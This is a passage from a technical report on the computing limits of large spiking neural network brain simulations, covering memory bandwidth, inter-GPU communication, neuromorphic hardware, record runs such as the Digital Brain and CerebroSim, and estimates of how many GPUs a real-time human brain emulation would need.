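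The conclusion about human speed is weaker, because it depends on how often a simulation has to read each synapse. Reading each one about 100 times a second would give human speed, which fits a network that updates every connection every 10 milliseconds. A simulator that updates every synapse at every 0.1-millisecond step needs 10,000 reads per second, so it would run 150 times slower than human speed on Rubin GPUs with full memories. An event-driven simulator needs only one to eight reads per second, so it could run at 8 to 67 times human speed on the same GPUs if bandwidth were the only limit.

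The limit also applies only to GPUs with full memories. Spreading the same network over four times as many GPUs lets each one read its share four times as often, but it also increases the traffic between GPUs, which Cannell's calculation does not include.

### Which resource limits which neuron model

Cremonesi and Schürmann built a mathematical model that predicts run time from a processor's speed, its caches and memory, and the network between machines. They applied it to their three neuron models, using an 18-core Intel server processor as the reference machine, and also estimated results for a GPU-like chip based on NVIDIA's V100.

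| Neuron model | Neurons in real time on one processor | Main limit on one processor | Main limit on the GPU-like chip | Main limit on a large cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, current-based | About 16,000 | Memory bandwidth, mostly for spike delivery | Memory delay and number of simultaneous requests | Network delay |
| Point, conductance-based | About 800 | Memory bandwidth | Memory bandwidth | Network delay |
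| Branched, conductance-based | 1 or 2 | Memory bandwidth (about 60% of run time), then arithmetic and caches | A mixture of arithmetic and bandwidth | Network delay |

The neuron counts assume that the processor fetches all its data from main memory at every step. All three models used more than 90% of the memory bandwidth before all 18 cores were busy, so more cores would have helped little.

Arithmetic matters most for branched neurons. Spike delivery rarely takes more than 10% of their run time, according to *Analytic Performance Modeling and Analysis of Detailed Neuron Simulations*, so the firing rate hardly affects their speed. For both kinds of point neuron, run time grows in proportion to the firing rate once activity is high. Cremonesi and Schürmann expected plasticity to slow current-based networks too, because learning rules, like spike delivery, access scattered synapses.

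The GPU-like chip was seven to nine times faster than the Intel processor for all three models. The prediction that memory delay would limit current-based neurons on the GPU-like chip is less certain, because the calculation used the Intel processor's delay instead of a GPU's.

The analysis of clusters covered up to about 1,000 processes and 100 million neurons. Adding machines helped at first, then less and less, and eventually made the simulation slower. Network delay (the time before a message starts to arrive) always became the main limit eventually, and network bandwidth never did. The delay also narrows the speed gap between simple and detailed neurons. On ten processes, a large network of point neurons ran about 10,000 times faster than one of branched neurons, but on a large cluster it ran only about 100 times faster.

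They concluded that fast brain-scale simulation on general-purpose supercomputers would probably not be feasible in the near future. That conclusion rests partly on the assumption that processes share spikes by passing data around a ring, so the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of processes. In recursive doubling, processes exchange data in pairs, then each pair exchanges its combined data with another pair, and so on. A thousand processes then need 10 rounds instead of 999. At 0.5 microseconds per round, the delay of a modern connection, the ring takes 0.5 milliseconds and doubling takes 5 microseconds. Of the two, only doubling could complete an exchange within a 0.1-millisecond step.

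### Measured speeds

Most speed comparisons use the cortical microcircuit, a model of the cortex beneath one square millimetre of surface, with 77,169 point neurons and about 300 million synapses. When it appeared in 2014, simulating one second of activity took several minutes. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) gives three reasons for its popularity: it has a realistic number of synapses per neuron, it runs on modest hardware, and larger networks should be easier to simulate relative to their size because they are less densely connected.

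The table shows some of the results that Senk and colleagues collected. It includes two types of specialized hardware, SpiNNaker (a machine built from many small, low-power processors) and FPGAs (chips whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture).

| Hardware | Year | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 machines with ordinary processors (NEST) | 2018 | 2.5 | 9.9 µJ |
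| One V100 GPU (GeNN) | 2018 | 1.8 | 0.47 µJ |
| 12 SpiNNaker boards | 2019 | 1.0 | 0.60 µJ |
| 2 machines with ordinary processors (NEST) | 2022 | 0.53 | 0.48 µJ |
| 345 FPGAs (IBM INC-3000) | 2022 | 0.25 | 0.28 µJ |
| One RTX 4090 GPU (NEST GPU) | 2023 | 0.39 | 0.10 µJ |
| One RTX 4090 GPU (GeNN) | 2023 | 0.27 | 0.074 µJ |
| 35 FPGAs (neuroAIx) | 2023 | 0.05 | 0.048 µJ |

A microjoule (µJ) is a millionth of a joule. The studies did not all use the same kind of background input to the network, so small differences mean little.

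The fastest GPU run in the table took 27 microseconds per step. In each step, about 25 neurons spike and deliver 96,000 synaptic events. At 25 bytes per event, these would use about 9% of the GPU's memory bandwidth of 1 TB per second. Kernel launches take at least 10 microseconds, more than a third of the step, if the delay researchers measured on an older machine is a fair guide. Neither arithmetic nor memory bandwidth limits this run, because the network is too small to keep the GPU busy and fixed delays take up much of the time.

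Fixed delays also make a GPU's clock speed a poor guide to how fast it can run a brain model. The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* puts the shortest possible matrix multiplication on an A100 at about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 clock cycles.

Kernel launches don't limit the speed of larger networks. When Golosio and colleagues ran the macaque visual cortex model on 32 V100 GPUs, with one area on each, it ran 15.0 times slower than real time, with a standard deviation of 1.7 between runs as the network's activity varied. Each 0.1-millisecond step therefore took 1.5 milliseconds, of which kernel launches were a negligible part.

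The microcircuit result gives a rough idea of how much of this comes from the connections between areas. An average area in the macaque model has about 2.5 times as many synapses as the microcircuit, which a single V100 ran at a factor of 1.8. If run time grows with the number of synapses, one area would run at a factor of about 4.6, and the full model was three times slower. The comparison is loose because the two results come from different simulators, but it suggests that exchanging spikes and waiting for other GPUs took well over half the time. This agrees with Golosio and colleagues' view that communication between machines is the main bottleneck for large networks of point neurons.

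### Small messages and waiting

Communication would limit the speed of a cortex-scale run on the example cluster of 31,250 H100s. The model has 10 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, so each GPU would hold 320,000 neurons. At 8 spikes per second, 256 of those neurons spike in each step. If the connections are random, each neuron has targets on about 27% of the other GPUs. With point-to-point exchange, every GPU would therefore send each of the others a packet of about 70 spikes, or about 280 bytes at 4 bytes per spike. It would have to send 31,249 of these packets every 0.1 milliseconds.

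Networks handle small packets inefficiently. An H100 in a typical cluster has a network link that carries 50 GB per second in each direction, so sending a 280-byte packet takes about 6 nanoseconds. But the packet takes at least 500 nanoseconds to arrive on a modern InfiniBand network and about 5 microseconds on an older one. Messages in the CerebroSim runs were nearly this small, averaging 357 bytes.

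The total amount of data also exceeds what the link can carry. The packets add up to nearly 9 MB per GPU per step, or almost 90 GB per second in real time, while the link carries 50 GB per second. Collective exchange, in which every GPU receives every spike, would need 320 GB per second. Cremonesi and Schürmann's finding that network bandwidth never dominates at 100 million neurons therefore doesn't hold at 10 billion. At one spike per neuron per second, point-to-point exchange would need only 11 GB per second, but the packets would shrink to 35 bytes.

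Keeping neighbouring neurons on the same GPU would reduce all these figures, but it can leave some GPUs with more work than others, because brain areas differ in size and activity. NEST assigns neurons to the machines in turn, which balances the work but scatters each neuron's neighbours across machines.

Waiting also slows the simulation, because every GPU must receive the spikes it needs before it can continue. A GPU can be late because of a burst of local activity or a brief interruption by the operating system. If each of 1,000 GPUs had an independent 1% chance of being late in any step, at least one would delay almost every step. Recording the results takes time too. In the Leonardo runs, turning off spike recording cut the run time by about 20% at the fastest memory setting.

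### Using delays to exchange spikes less often

Simulators can send fewer, larger messages by exchanging spikes only once per shortest synaptic delay, as CoreNEURON does. If the shortest delay between GPUs is 1 millisecond, the 280-byte packets in the example grow to 2,800 bytes and the GPUs send a tenth as many. The GPUs also wait for one another a tenth as often, and brief slowdowns average out between exchanges. The total amount of data stays the same, so this doesn't help once network bandwidth is the limit.

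*Multi-GPU SNN Simulation with Static Load Balancing* (2021) also describes a way to exchange spikes while the GPUs compute. Each batch of steps covers a simulated time equal to the synaptic delay. After the first half of a batch, the GPUs start sending its spikes and compute the second half during the transfer. This works because no GPU needs those spikes until the next batch. If computing the second half takes longer than the transfer, the exchange adds nothing to the run time.

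Longer intervals also reduce memory traffic within each machine. A processor can advance one neuron through all the steps of an interval before moving to the next, so it fetches the neuron's data from main memory once and then reuses the cached copy. According to Cremonesi and Schürmann, this helps conductance-based models most, because those models update every synapse at every step. It doesn't reduce the memory traffic from delivering spikes.

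The shortest delay sets the interval between spike exchanges for the whole network. In a model that draws its delays at random, a single delay of 0.1 milliseconds between two GPUs forces an exchange at every step. Cremonesi and Schürmann's conductance-based point-neuron model has this problem because its shortest delay equals its time step. In real brains, signals between distant areas take several milliseconds, so GPUs that share an area could exchange spikes often over their fast local links, while groups simulating distant areas could exchange them less often.

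Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, removed the dependence on the shortest delay. In their method, each process continues without waiting for spikes from the others and saves the recent states of its neurons. If a spike arrives after the step when it should have taken effect, the process returns the affected neuron to its earlier state and recalculates the steps since then. If the neuron turns out to have fired by mistake, the process sends an "anti-spike", which subtracts the mistaken input from the targets. All the processes synchronize every 20 steps, or 2 milliseconds, which limits how far back a correction can reach. With longer intervals, the extra corrections cancelled out the savings.

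They also reduced the number of messages by arranging the processes in a virtual grid. Each process communicates directly only with those in its own row and column. Messages for any other process go through one intermediary, which combines them with its own. In the largest test, which used 696 processes, each one communicated directly with about 50 others instead of 695.

Feng and colleagues modified the CORTEX simulator and tested it on a model of 116 areas of marmoset cortex, with 9.7 million neurons and 37 billion synapses, using up to 174 machines with ordinary processors. On 174 machines, communication and waiting took more than 70% of the original CORTEX's run time. The new method was up to 1.4 times faster. It simulated 1.5 seconds of activity in 13.0 seconds, a real-time factor of 8.7.

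The new method was also 22.6 times faster than NEST on 174 machines, but this overstates its advantage because NEST slowed down as the cluster grew, from 72 seconds on 58 machines to 295 seconds on 174. Comparing each program's best time gives a factor of 5.5. Tripling the number of machines made the new method only 1.4 times faster. On the much smaller microcircuit, it was slightly slower than CORTEX on one machine and 1.1 times faster on two. These results show that less frequent synchronization helps large, unevenly connected networks, but nobody has yet shown the same gain on a GPU cluster.

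### Chips that put memory beside computation

Neuromorphic hardware, which imitates some of the brain's organization, addresses both memory traffic and communication. In SpiNNaker, each chip has 18 small processors and a router that can copy one spike to many destinations. This suits messages of a few bytes, which ordinary networks handle badly. In 2018 SpiNNaker ran the microcircuit 20 times slower than real time, because the software distributed the neurons poorly. A year later, with better software and twice as many boards of the same chips, it ran the microcircuit in real time.

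*Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019), which reports that result, distinguishes true real time from mean real time. In a true real-time simulation, the hardware processes all of a step's spikes within that step. A mean real-time simulation keeps pace only on average, so it can fall behind during a burst of spikes and catch up later. That is harmless in most research, but it could matter for a simulated brain that controls a robot. The paper also notes that a Jetson TX2, a small GPU for embedded devices, used only 0.3 µJ per synaptic event but ran 25 times slower than real time, so the most energy-efficient hardware isn't necessarily the fastest.

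Memory bandwidth still limits SpiNNaker. Cremonesi and Schürmann point out that each node's bandwidth restricts how many synaptic variables it can read per step, so SpiNNaker can't simulate some kinds of synapse in real time.

The fastest simulation of the full microcircuit ran on neuroAIx, a system of 35 FPGA boards, at 20 times real-time speed, or 5 microseconds per step. Senk and colleagues note that current software for ordinary processors takes longer than that just to communicate between machines. Newer FPGA systems use fewer chips. *NeuroRing* (Al Hafiz and Podobas, 2026) reports a real-time factor of 0.83 with two FPGAs and cites an earlier system that reached 0.79 with one, using 0.021 µJ per event. A single RTX 4090 is about three times faster than either, but it uses more than three times as much energy per event as the one-FPGA system.

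NeuroRing keeps its synapses in high-bandwidth memory, as a GPU does, rather than beside its arithmetic circuits. Each synapse takes 8 bytes. The neurons' voltages and the delay buffers are in on-chip memory, so the scattered additions never leave the chip. The connections travel around a ring of processing cores, sorted so that those with the nearest destinations go first. This design avoids the most wasteful part of spike delivery, but each chip can hold only as many neurons as fit in its on-chip memory.

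BrainScaleS is the closest match to Cannell's proposal. It gives every neuron its own analogue circuit and runs 10,000 times faster than real time. Only a reduced version of the microcircuit fits on it, and simulating that version takes about 12 billionths of a joule per synaptic event. Estimates for the brain are 16,000 to 630,000 times lower.

Peking University's *PKU-led research team develops world’s first chip matching speed of human brain* (2026) describes a chip that stores numbers in phase-change memristors, components whose electrical conductance serves as memory, and calculates in the same array. The chip was tested on reconstructing the folded surface of a brain as a three-dimensional shape, which is useful in surgery and diagnosis. Chik (2026), in *Chinese team’s brain-mimicking chip ‘up to 478 times faster than Nvidia GPU’*, reports that it did this 50 to 478 times faster than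 systems based on the A100, and *A sub–10-millisecond neural dynamical system based on phase-change memristors* (2026) gives a response time of 2.12 milliseconds for the same task. The chip did not simulate spiking neurons in these tests, so the results can't be compared with those for the microcircuit.

Extrapolating from past improvements in chip manufacturing, Senk and colleagues expect ordinary processors and GPUs to have difficulty running the microcircuit at ten times real time without much better algorithms, but consider a hundred times real time plausible for SpiNNaker-like and FPGA designs. At that speed, each simulation step would take 1 microsecond, about the time two messages sent one after the other take to cross a modern InfiniBand network.

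These results come from a network with 300 million synapses, and a cortex of 100 trillion has over 300,000 times as many. If every 300 million synapses took 35 boards, as in the neuroAIx run, a cortex would need nearly 12 million boards. Those boards would also have to exchange spikes over much longer distances, so a whole cortex might not run as fast as one microcircuit.

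## How large and how fast are the simulations run so far?

Two research teams have simulated networks of 86 billion point neurons, as many as a human brain has. Both networks have fewer synapses than a human cortex alone, and none of the synapses can learn. The table compares these two runs with older and smaller ones. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Digital Twin Brain*, collected the sizes and speeds of the two oldest runs.

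| Run | Processors | Neurons | Synapses | Neuron model | Are synapses stored, and can they learn? | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM "cat-scale" run, 2009 | 147,456 CPUs | 1.6 billion | 8.9 trillion | Point | Stored, can learn | 643 times the firing rate |
| NEST on the K computer, 2014 | 82,944 CPU nodes | 1.9 billion | 11.1 trillion | Point | Stored, some can learn | 2,480 |
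| Macaque visual cortex, GeNN, 2020 | 1 GPU | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point | Regenerated, fixed | 460–500 |
| Digital Brain, 2024 | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point | Stored, fixed | 65–119 |
| Macaque visual cortex, NEST GPU, 2025 | 32 GPUs | 4.1 million | 24 billion | Point | Stored, fixed | 15 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku, 2025 | 145,728 CPU nodes | 9 million | 26 billion | Compartment | Not specified | Not specified |
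| CerebroSim, 2026 | 18,432 CPU nodes | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point | Stored or regenerated, fixed | Not specified |

"Not specified" marks details missing from the Fugaku team's announcement or the CerebroSim paper. The real-time factors are only roughly comparable, because firing rates and time steps differ. The Digital Brain updates each neuron a tenth as often as the K computer run did, because its time step is 1 millisecond instead of 0.1 milliseconds.

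### Earlier runs on ordinary processors

IBM's 2009 simulation ran on a supercomputer with 144 terabytes of memory, about 16 bytes per synapse. IBM called the simulation "cat-scale" because it had at least as many neurons and synapses as a cat's cortex. Simulating one second of activity took 643 seconds for each spike per second in the neurons' average firing rate, or about 3.4 hours at the 19 spikes per second that Lu and colleagues list for the run.

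Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project, called the announcement a hoax in an open letter to IBM. His project was using an IBM supercomputer to simulate a small column of rat cortex in much more detail, down to the ion channels. He mainly objected that IBM's point neurons left out almost everything that makes real neurons complex, so a billion of them were not equivalent to a cat's brain. IBM stood by the work and described it as a step towards brain-inspired chips.

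IBM's numbers were not really in dispute, and the run was a sound test of the hardware. But Markram was right that the numbers did not show whether the network worked like a cat's brain, and the name "cat-scale" made that easy to miss. Eugene Izhikevich had already simulated a larger network in 2005, with 100 billion point neurons on 27 processors. He did this by regenerating the synapses, and one second of activity took 50 days.

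In 2012 IBM simulated a much larger network with Compass, a simulator for its planned TrueNorth chip. The network had 65 billion neurons and 16 trillion synapses, and each neuron fired 8 times per second on average. The simulation ran 388 times slower than real time. The number of neurons was close to that of a human brain, but the number of synapses was not, because each neuron had only about 250.

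Researchers in Japan and Germany used the K computer, a supercomputer with 16 GB of memory per node, for several of the next large runs. NEST's 2014 simulation took 41 minutes to simulate each second of activity. Its nodes had 1.3 petabytes of memory in total, or 120 bytes per synapse, nearly five times what NEST GPU's developers now plan for. NEST then sent every neuron's spikes to every process. A redesign published in 2018 sends each process only the spikes it needs.

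A more realistic layout of connections also made simulation faster. A 2019 study used 63,504 of the K computer's nodes to simulate a sheet of cortex with 6 billion neurons and 24.5 trillion synapses. The probability of a connection depended on distance, so much of the traffic could stay between neighbouring nodes. Simulating one second of activity took 322 seconds at a firing rate of 4 spikes per second. This network had more than twice as many synapses as the 2014 one and ran almost eight times faster, although firing rates may explain part of the difference in speed.

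The cerebellum is easier to simulate because most of its neurons have few inputs. A team used all 82,944 available nodes to simulate 68 billion cerebellar neurons, roughly the number in a human cerebellum, and the simulation ran several hundred times slower than real time. Researchers using 1,280 processors on another Japanese machine, Shoubu, simulated a cerebellum of a billion neurons slightly faster than real time.

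### The Digital Brain

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) presents the largest brain simulation on GPUs so far. The final version appeared in *Nature Computational Science* in December 2024. The team, mostly at Fudan University in Shanghai, used 3,503 machines with four GPUs each.

They based the network on brain scans of one person, Jianfeng Feng, the paper's corresponding author. They divided the brain into 23,863 voxels, cubes 3 millimetres on a side, and gave each voxel a number of neurons proportional to its grey matter. They used diffusion MRI, which traces bundles of nerve fibres by the movement of water along them, to estimate the probability that neurons in one voxel connect to neurons in another. For connections within a cortical voxel, they used measurements from the visual cortex of cats. The program then drew individual connections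 at random according to these probabilities.

The Digital Brain's 47.8 trillion synapses seem to include each connection twice. The model has 16.3 billion cortical neurons with an average of 1,000 inputs each, 69 billion cerebellar neurons with 100, and fewer than a billion others. That comes to 23.9 trillion connections, exactly half the published figure. This is probably because every connection acts through two types of receptor, one fast and one slow, and the team counted each as a synapse. By the definition used for the other runs, the model has about 24 trillion synapses, less than a quarter as many as CerebroSim.

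Sources also disagree about whether the Digital Brain stores each synapse individually. Golosio and colleagues write that it does not, but the supplement to the Digital Brain paper describes a table with an entry for every connection, which records the source GPU, the source neuron, the type and the strength. The GPUs have 224 terabytes of memory in total, or 9.4 bytes per connection, which is enough if each entry is compact. The model saves space by having no delays.

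At average firing rates of 7, 15 and 30 spikes per second, the simulation ran 65, 79 and 119 times slower than real time. The run time grew much less than the firing rate, so much of it was spent on work that does not depend on the number of spikes. At 7 spikes per second, each GPU processed about 180 million synaptic events per second of computing (24 trillion × 7 ÷ 65 ÷ 14,012). A single RTX 4090, with about the same memory bandwidth, processes about 3.6 billion when running the cortical microcircuit.

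Splitting the network across thousands of GPUs probably accounts for much of that twentyfold gap. In *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu and colleagues compare a scan-based network of 15 billion neurons with an artificial one of the same size whose voxels each connect to only two neighbours. The artificial network ran considerably faster. Yet traffic between machines in the full simulation averaged only 0.8 to 1.4 GB per second, over links that can carry 25 GB per second. This suggests that small messages, uneven traffic and waiting for the slowest GPU mattered more than bandwidth.

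To reduce these delays, the team put neurons that often communicate with each other on the same GPU, which cut the heaviest traffic between GPUs by up to half. They also divided the GPUs into groups. A GPU sends spikes for another group to a "bridge" GPU in its own group, which passes them on, so each GPU needs far fewer direct connections.

Steps of 1 millisecond save computing time but reduce accuracy. Over one second of activity, the neurons' voltages differed by about 5% from those computed with steps a thousand times shorter, and the error grows in longer runs. The team considered this acceptable because they compared the model with brain scans taken every 0.8 seconds.

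### What the fit to brain scans shows

Those scans were functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. The team fitted a smaller version of the network, with 200 million neurons and 100 synapses per neuron, to the scans instead of the full one. They ran this version and used a standard model of blood flow to convert its firing rates into a predicted MRI signal.

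After each scan, an algorithm called an ensemble Kalman filter compared the predicted signal with the measured one and adjusted the typical synapse strength in each voxel to reduce the difference. The synapse strengths in the 86-billion-neuron network came from the distributions fitted this way.

With Feng at rest, the simulated and measured signals had an average correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in perfect proportion. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the algorithm kept adjusting the model to follow the same signals that the team then compared it with. The team also shifted the simulated signal by two scans, or 1.6 seconds, because that shift gave the highest correlation. The result shows that the network is flexible enough to follow a brain scan, but a network with the wrong connections might too.

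The scans also contain little information about individual neurons. An average cortical voxel in the model has about 830,000 neurons, which at 7 spikes per second each produce nearly 5 million spikes between scans. The scanner records only one number for the voxel per scan, and an enormous number of different spike patterns would give the same number.

A second experiment was a better test. The participant, one of the authors, looked at 30 pictures and rated how pleasant they were. The team fitted the model's input only to the signal from the primary visual cortex and let activity spread from there through the network as fitted at rest. The correlation was 0.98 in the fitted area but averaged 0.53 across the brain, with 0.79 in the cerebellum and 0.35 in the brainstem. Regions with more connections to the visual area matched better, which suggests that the large-scale wiring from the scans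 carries some information.

The model's activity also predicted the participant's ratings with a correlation of 0.575, enough to account for about a third of the variation. But the model's input was a real visual cortex's recorded response to the pictures, which may already have contained information about the ratings. Wang and Aimone call the work an important computational milestone and add that the experiments can only "paint the brain in broad strokes".

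### A mouse cortex with branched neurons

In November 2025, researchers from the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese organizations presented a much smaller network with far more detailed neurons. It models the whole mouse cortex with 9 million compartment-model neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 regions. They ran it on 145,728 of the 158,976 nodes in Fugaku, the successor to the K computer.

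According to Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation*, the model combines two Allen Institute data collections, one on the shapes and electrical behaviour of cell types and one on the connections between regions. The Institute's modelling software turned these into a network, and the Neulite simulator calculated the network's activity.

The mouse simulation on Fugaku shows how much hardware branched neurons can need. The macaque visual cortex model has nearly as many synapses, but its neurons are points and it runs on 32 GPUs. In the mouse simulation, each Fugaku node handled about 62 neurons and 180,000 synapses. At 17 bytes each, those synapses would take about 3 megabytes, so the team must have used so many nodes for speed rather than to fit the network into memory.

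The announcement does not give a real-time factor. Its phrase "like watching biology in real time" refers to the simulation's level of detail, not its speed. The simulation probably ran slower than real time. Cremonesi and Schürmann estimate that an 18-core server processor can simulate only one or two branched neurons in real time. Fugaku's processors are considerably faster, but probably not fast enough to simulate 62 neurons each in real time.

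Feng and colleagues cite an estimated speed of 7.31 petaFLOP/s for the run. All of Fugaku can perform more than 400 petaFLOP/s, so the simulation used at most about 2% of the capacity of its nodes, even though branched neurons need far more arithmetic than point neurons.

The researchers hope to use the model to study how seizures spread and how Alzheimer's disease damages a network. It suits these questions better than a network of point neurons because many drugs and mutations act on ion channels that point neurons lack. The data describe typical cells and typical connections between regions, and software had to fill in the individual synapses, so the model isn't a copy of any particular mouse.

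### CerebroSim

CerebroSim is the largest of the recent runs, and it used no GPUs. Feng and colleagues, at Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou, ran it in 2026 on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer whose processors have 304 cores each. The network has 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons and 100 trillion synapses. They used MRI scans to set the number of neurons in each voxel and the connections between voxels, much as in the Digital Brain, but CerebroSim also includes synaptic delays.

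The simulation sustained 24.44 petaFLOP/s, about 1% of the combined peak of the nodes it ran on, which is about 2,200 petaFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic. Such a low share is expected because spiking networks have low arithmetic intensity.

Communication was harder than in the earlier runs because the program was split into 294,912 processes. Each process had to send spikes to about 19,000 others on average, and the messages were so short that sending them separately would have used less than a twentieth of a link's bandwidth. CerebroSim arranges the processes in a virtual grid and passes spikes along it in several hops. At each hop, it combines all the spikes going in the same direction into larger packets.

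The program also takes advantage of the delays by first sending the spikes that other processes need in the current step, then using spare network capacity to send spikes needed in later steps. Delays in the model average 76 steps and can be as long as 354. The paper doesn't directly state the length of a step, but 0.1 milliseconds would make these delays realistic, with an average of about 8 milliseconds.

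This method made the whole application 1.6 to 3.6 times faster than a version that sent every spike to every process. Most communication took place while the processors were calculating, so it added little to the run time.

Feng and colleagues also avoided the write collisions that other simulators handle with atomic operations. Each thread has a fixed set of target neurons and processes only the synapses leading to them, so two threads never write to the same neuron. This takes little extra memory because the threads use the spike list they already share.

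Regenerating synapses instead of storing them cut memory use to 22% in tests, but those tests covered only 0.78% of the brain's regions, on 144 nodes. It isn't clear whether the full run stored its synapses or regenerated them. The whole network needed at least 4,608 nodes, which have 2.7 petabytes of memory in total, or 27 bytes per synapse. That is close to what NEST GPU needs for each stored synapse on a large cluster, so the full run may well have stored them.

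When the team enlarged the network along with the machine, from 144 nodes to 18,432, the simulation phase kept 91% of its efficiency, or 77% with network setup and shutdown included. Quadrupling the number of nodes from 4,608 to 18,432 while keeping the whole-brain network the same size made the simulation run almost four times faster.

Further gains from adding nodes would probably be smaller. A network half the size kept 93% of its efficiency going from 2,304 to 9,216 nodes, but only 71% at 18,432. That last doubling of nodes made it about 1.5 times faster, because the processors no longer had enough calculation to do while data moved between nodes. A full-sized network would have the same amount of work per node on 36,864 nodes, and could run into the same limit there.

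The most important missing figure is the real-time factor. The calculations took between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds, but the paper does not clearly state how much biological time they simulated. If it was one second, the simulation ran nearly 3,000 times slower than real time, and if it was a minute, about 50 times slower.

The operation count suggests that the run simulated more than one second of activity. At 24.44 petaFLOP/s, the machine performed about 7 × 10^19 operations. If the run simulated only one second in 0.1-millisecond steps, that would be more than 80,000 operations per neuron per step, and an integrate-and-fire neuron needs about ten. But the count may include a lot of work besides updating neurons, such as generating random background input, so the simulated duration remains uncertain.

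To show what the model could do, Feng and colleagues compared a normal brain with an epileptic one. They plotted spikes from 5,638 neurons in four voxels, a very small sample of 86 billion, and described the epileptic activity as more irregular and clustered. They did not compare the simulated activity with recordings from patients, and they acknowledged that the output of spiking simulations does not yet match functional MRI signals well. They left out plasticity because there was too little biological evidence to set its parameters for a whole brain.

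### Has JUPITER simulated a whole cortex?

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a report of a cortex-scale spiking simulation on JUPITER, the European supercomputer in Jülich. The figure of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses is an extrapolation by NEST GPU's developers. Their largest actual run had 230 million neurons, about a ninetieth as many.

Some press coverage blurred the difference. Tangermann, in *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, reports that the team had "demonstrated" that a network of this size could run on JUPITER, but also accurately describes the simulation as still in preparation.

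Other large projects have run on JUPITER. NVIDIA's *At ISC, JUPITER Shows What Exascale Science Looks Like* includes a brain project, CytoNet, among the machine's main results by June 2026. CytoNet is an AI model that learned to recognize patterns of cells in images of 21 post-mortem brains. It ran on 4,096 of JUPITER's chips but does not simulate neural activity. A climate model has used 20,480 chips at once, so a single project can get access to most of the machine.

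The network should fit in JUPITER's memory. According to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), JUPITER has 23,536 chips, each combining a GPU with an ordinary processor and 96 GB of high-bandwidth memory. The high-bandwidth memory totals 2.3 petabytes, or 23 bytes for each of 100 trillion synapses. Each chip also has 120 GB of ordinary memory, where NEST GPU can keep its routing tables.

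Real-time speed is much less likely. Each machine has one 200-gigabit network link per GPU, which carries 25 GB per second. If the simulated neurons were randomly connected and fired 8 times a second, as in the Leonardo tests, each GPU would have to send about 120 GB for every second of biological time with point-to-point exchange. Communication alone would then make the simulation about five times slower than real time, or about 26 times slower if every GPU had to receive every spike over its own link. More realistic wiring would reduce the traffic, but waiting and small messages would add to the time.

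### What a large run can and cannot prove

Running a network with randomly generated connections still tests the hardware. The Digital Brain and CerebroSim show that existing supercomputers can run such a network with as many neurons as a human brain. They also measure how the running time is spent, and estimates from data sheets could not replace those measurements.

Even the hardware result applies only to the network that was simulated. The Digital Brain's cortical neurons have about a tenth as many synapses as real ones, and the model has no delays. CerebroSim has delays, but its 100 trillion synapses are spread across the whole brain and are at most 61% of the number in a human cortex alone. Neither run shows how fast the same machine would be if the synapses could learn.

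Size matters for some scientific questions. Markus Diesmann, who leads the Jülich project, told *New Scientist* that "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones". One reason is that random fluctuations change a neuron's total input by about 1% when it adds up 10,000 independent inputs, but by about 10% when it adds up only 100. Removing synapses to shrink a network therefore changes how its neurons behave, which a full-sized simulation avoids. Strengthening the remaining synapses doesn't fully correct the change.

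If Lu's team generated the Digital Brain again from the same scans but with a different random seed, almost every individual connection would change, but the memory use, the speed and probably the match with the MRI signals would stay about the same. These results therefore can't depend on which neuron connects to which. As far as neuroscientists know, a particular brain's memories and skills do depend on that.

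Thomas Nowotny, one of GeNN's developers, told *New Scientist* that researchers may be able to make simulations the size of a brain, but "we can't make simulations of the brain". Without a human connectome, nobody can check whether a network's wiring is right, and running the same statistical model on a larger computer won't change that.

Using an animal's real wiring can let even a small simulation make testable predictions about what individual neurons do. In 2024 researchers published a complete map of a fruit fly's brain, which has about 54.5 million synapses, and Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to simulate the brain with simple integrate-and-fire neurons. When they activated the model's sugar-detecting neurons, it correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond to taste and help start feeding. CerebroSim has nearly two million times as many synapses as the fly model, which needs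 less than a gigabyte for its synapses at 17 bytes each and so fits on a laptop.

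## How many GPUs would a real-time human brain take, and what would it cost?

Storing a human brain's synapses and the extra variables needed for learning would take about 44,000 H100s or 12,000 of the largest GPUs on sale in 2026. Renting either set would cost about $130,000 an hour. It is much less certain that those GPUs could simulate the brain in real time, since the fastest brain-sized simulation with a known speed ran 65 times slower than real time.

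These figures correct and update the most complete recent estimate, which comes from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an essay the user djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026. Its central estimate is 20,000 H100s at $40,000 an hour. The AI model Claude wrote most of the appendices, including the one with the hardware calculation, and djbinder also used it extensively for the main text.

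### From 200,000 GPUs to 20,000

The more complex scenario of Zanichelli and colleagues needs 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Dividing this by the H100's 67 teraFLOP/s gives 209,000 GPUs.

Memory bandwidth raises the first estimate. A simulator that reads 16 bytes for each of 170 trillion synapses, 10,000 times a second, moves 27 exabytes per second, which is the full bandwidth of about 9 million H100s. The essay reduces this to between 400,000 and 1 million GPUs by assuming that they can reuse fetched data about ten times. That is plausible if the shortest synaptic delay is 1 millisecond, because a GPU could then compute ten steps for each synapse per fetch.

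With long-term plasticity added, the simulation needs 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s and 5 PB of memory. Two savings then bring the arithmetic down.

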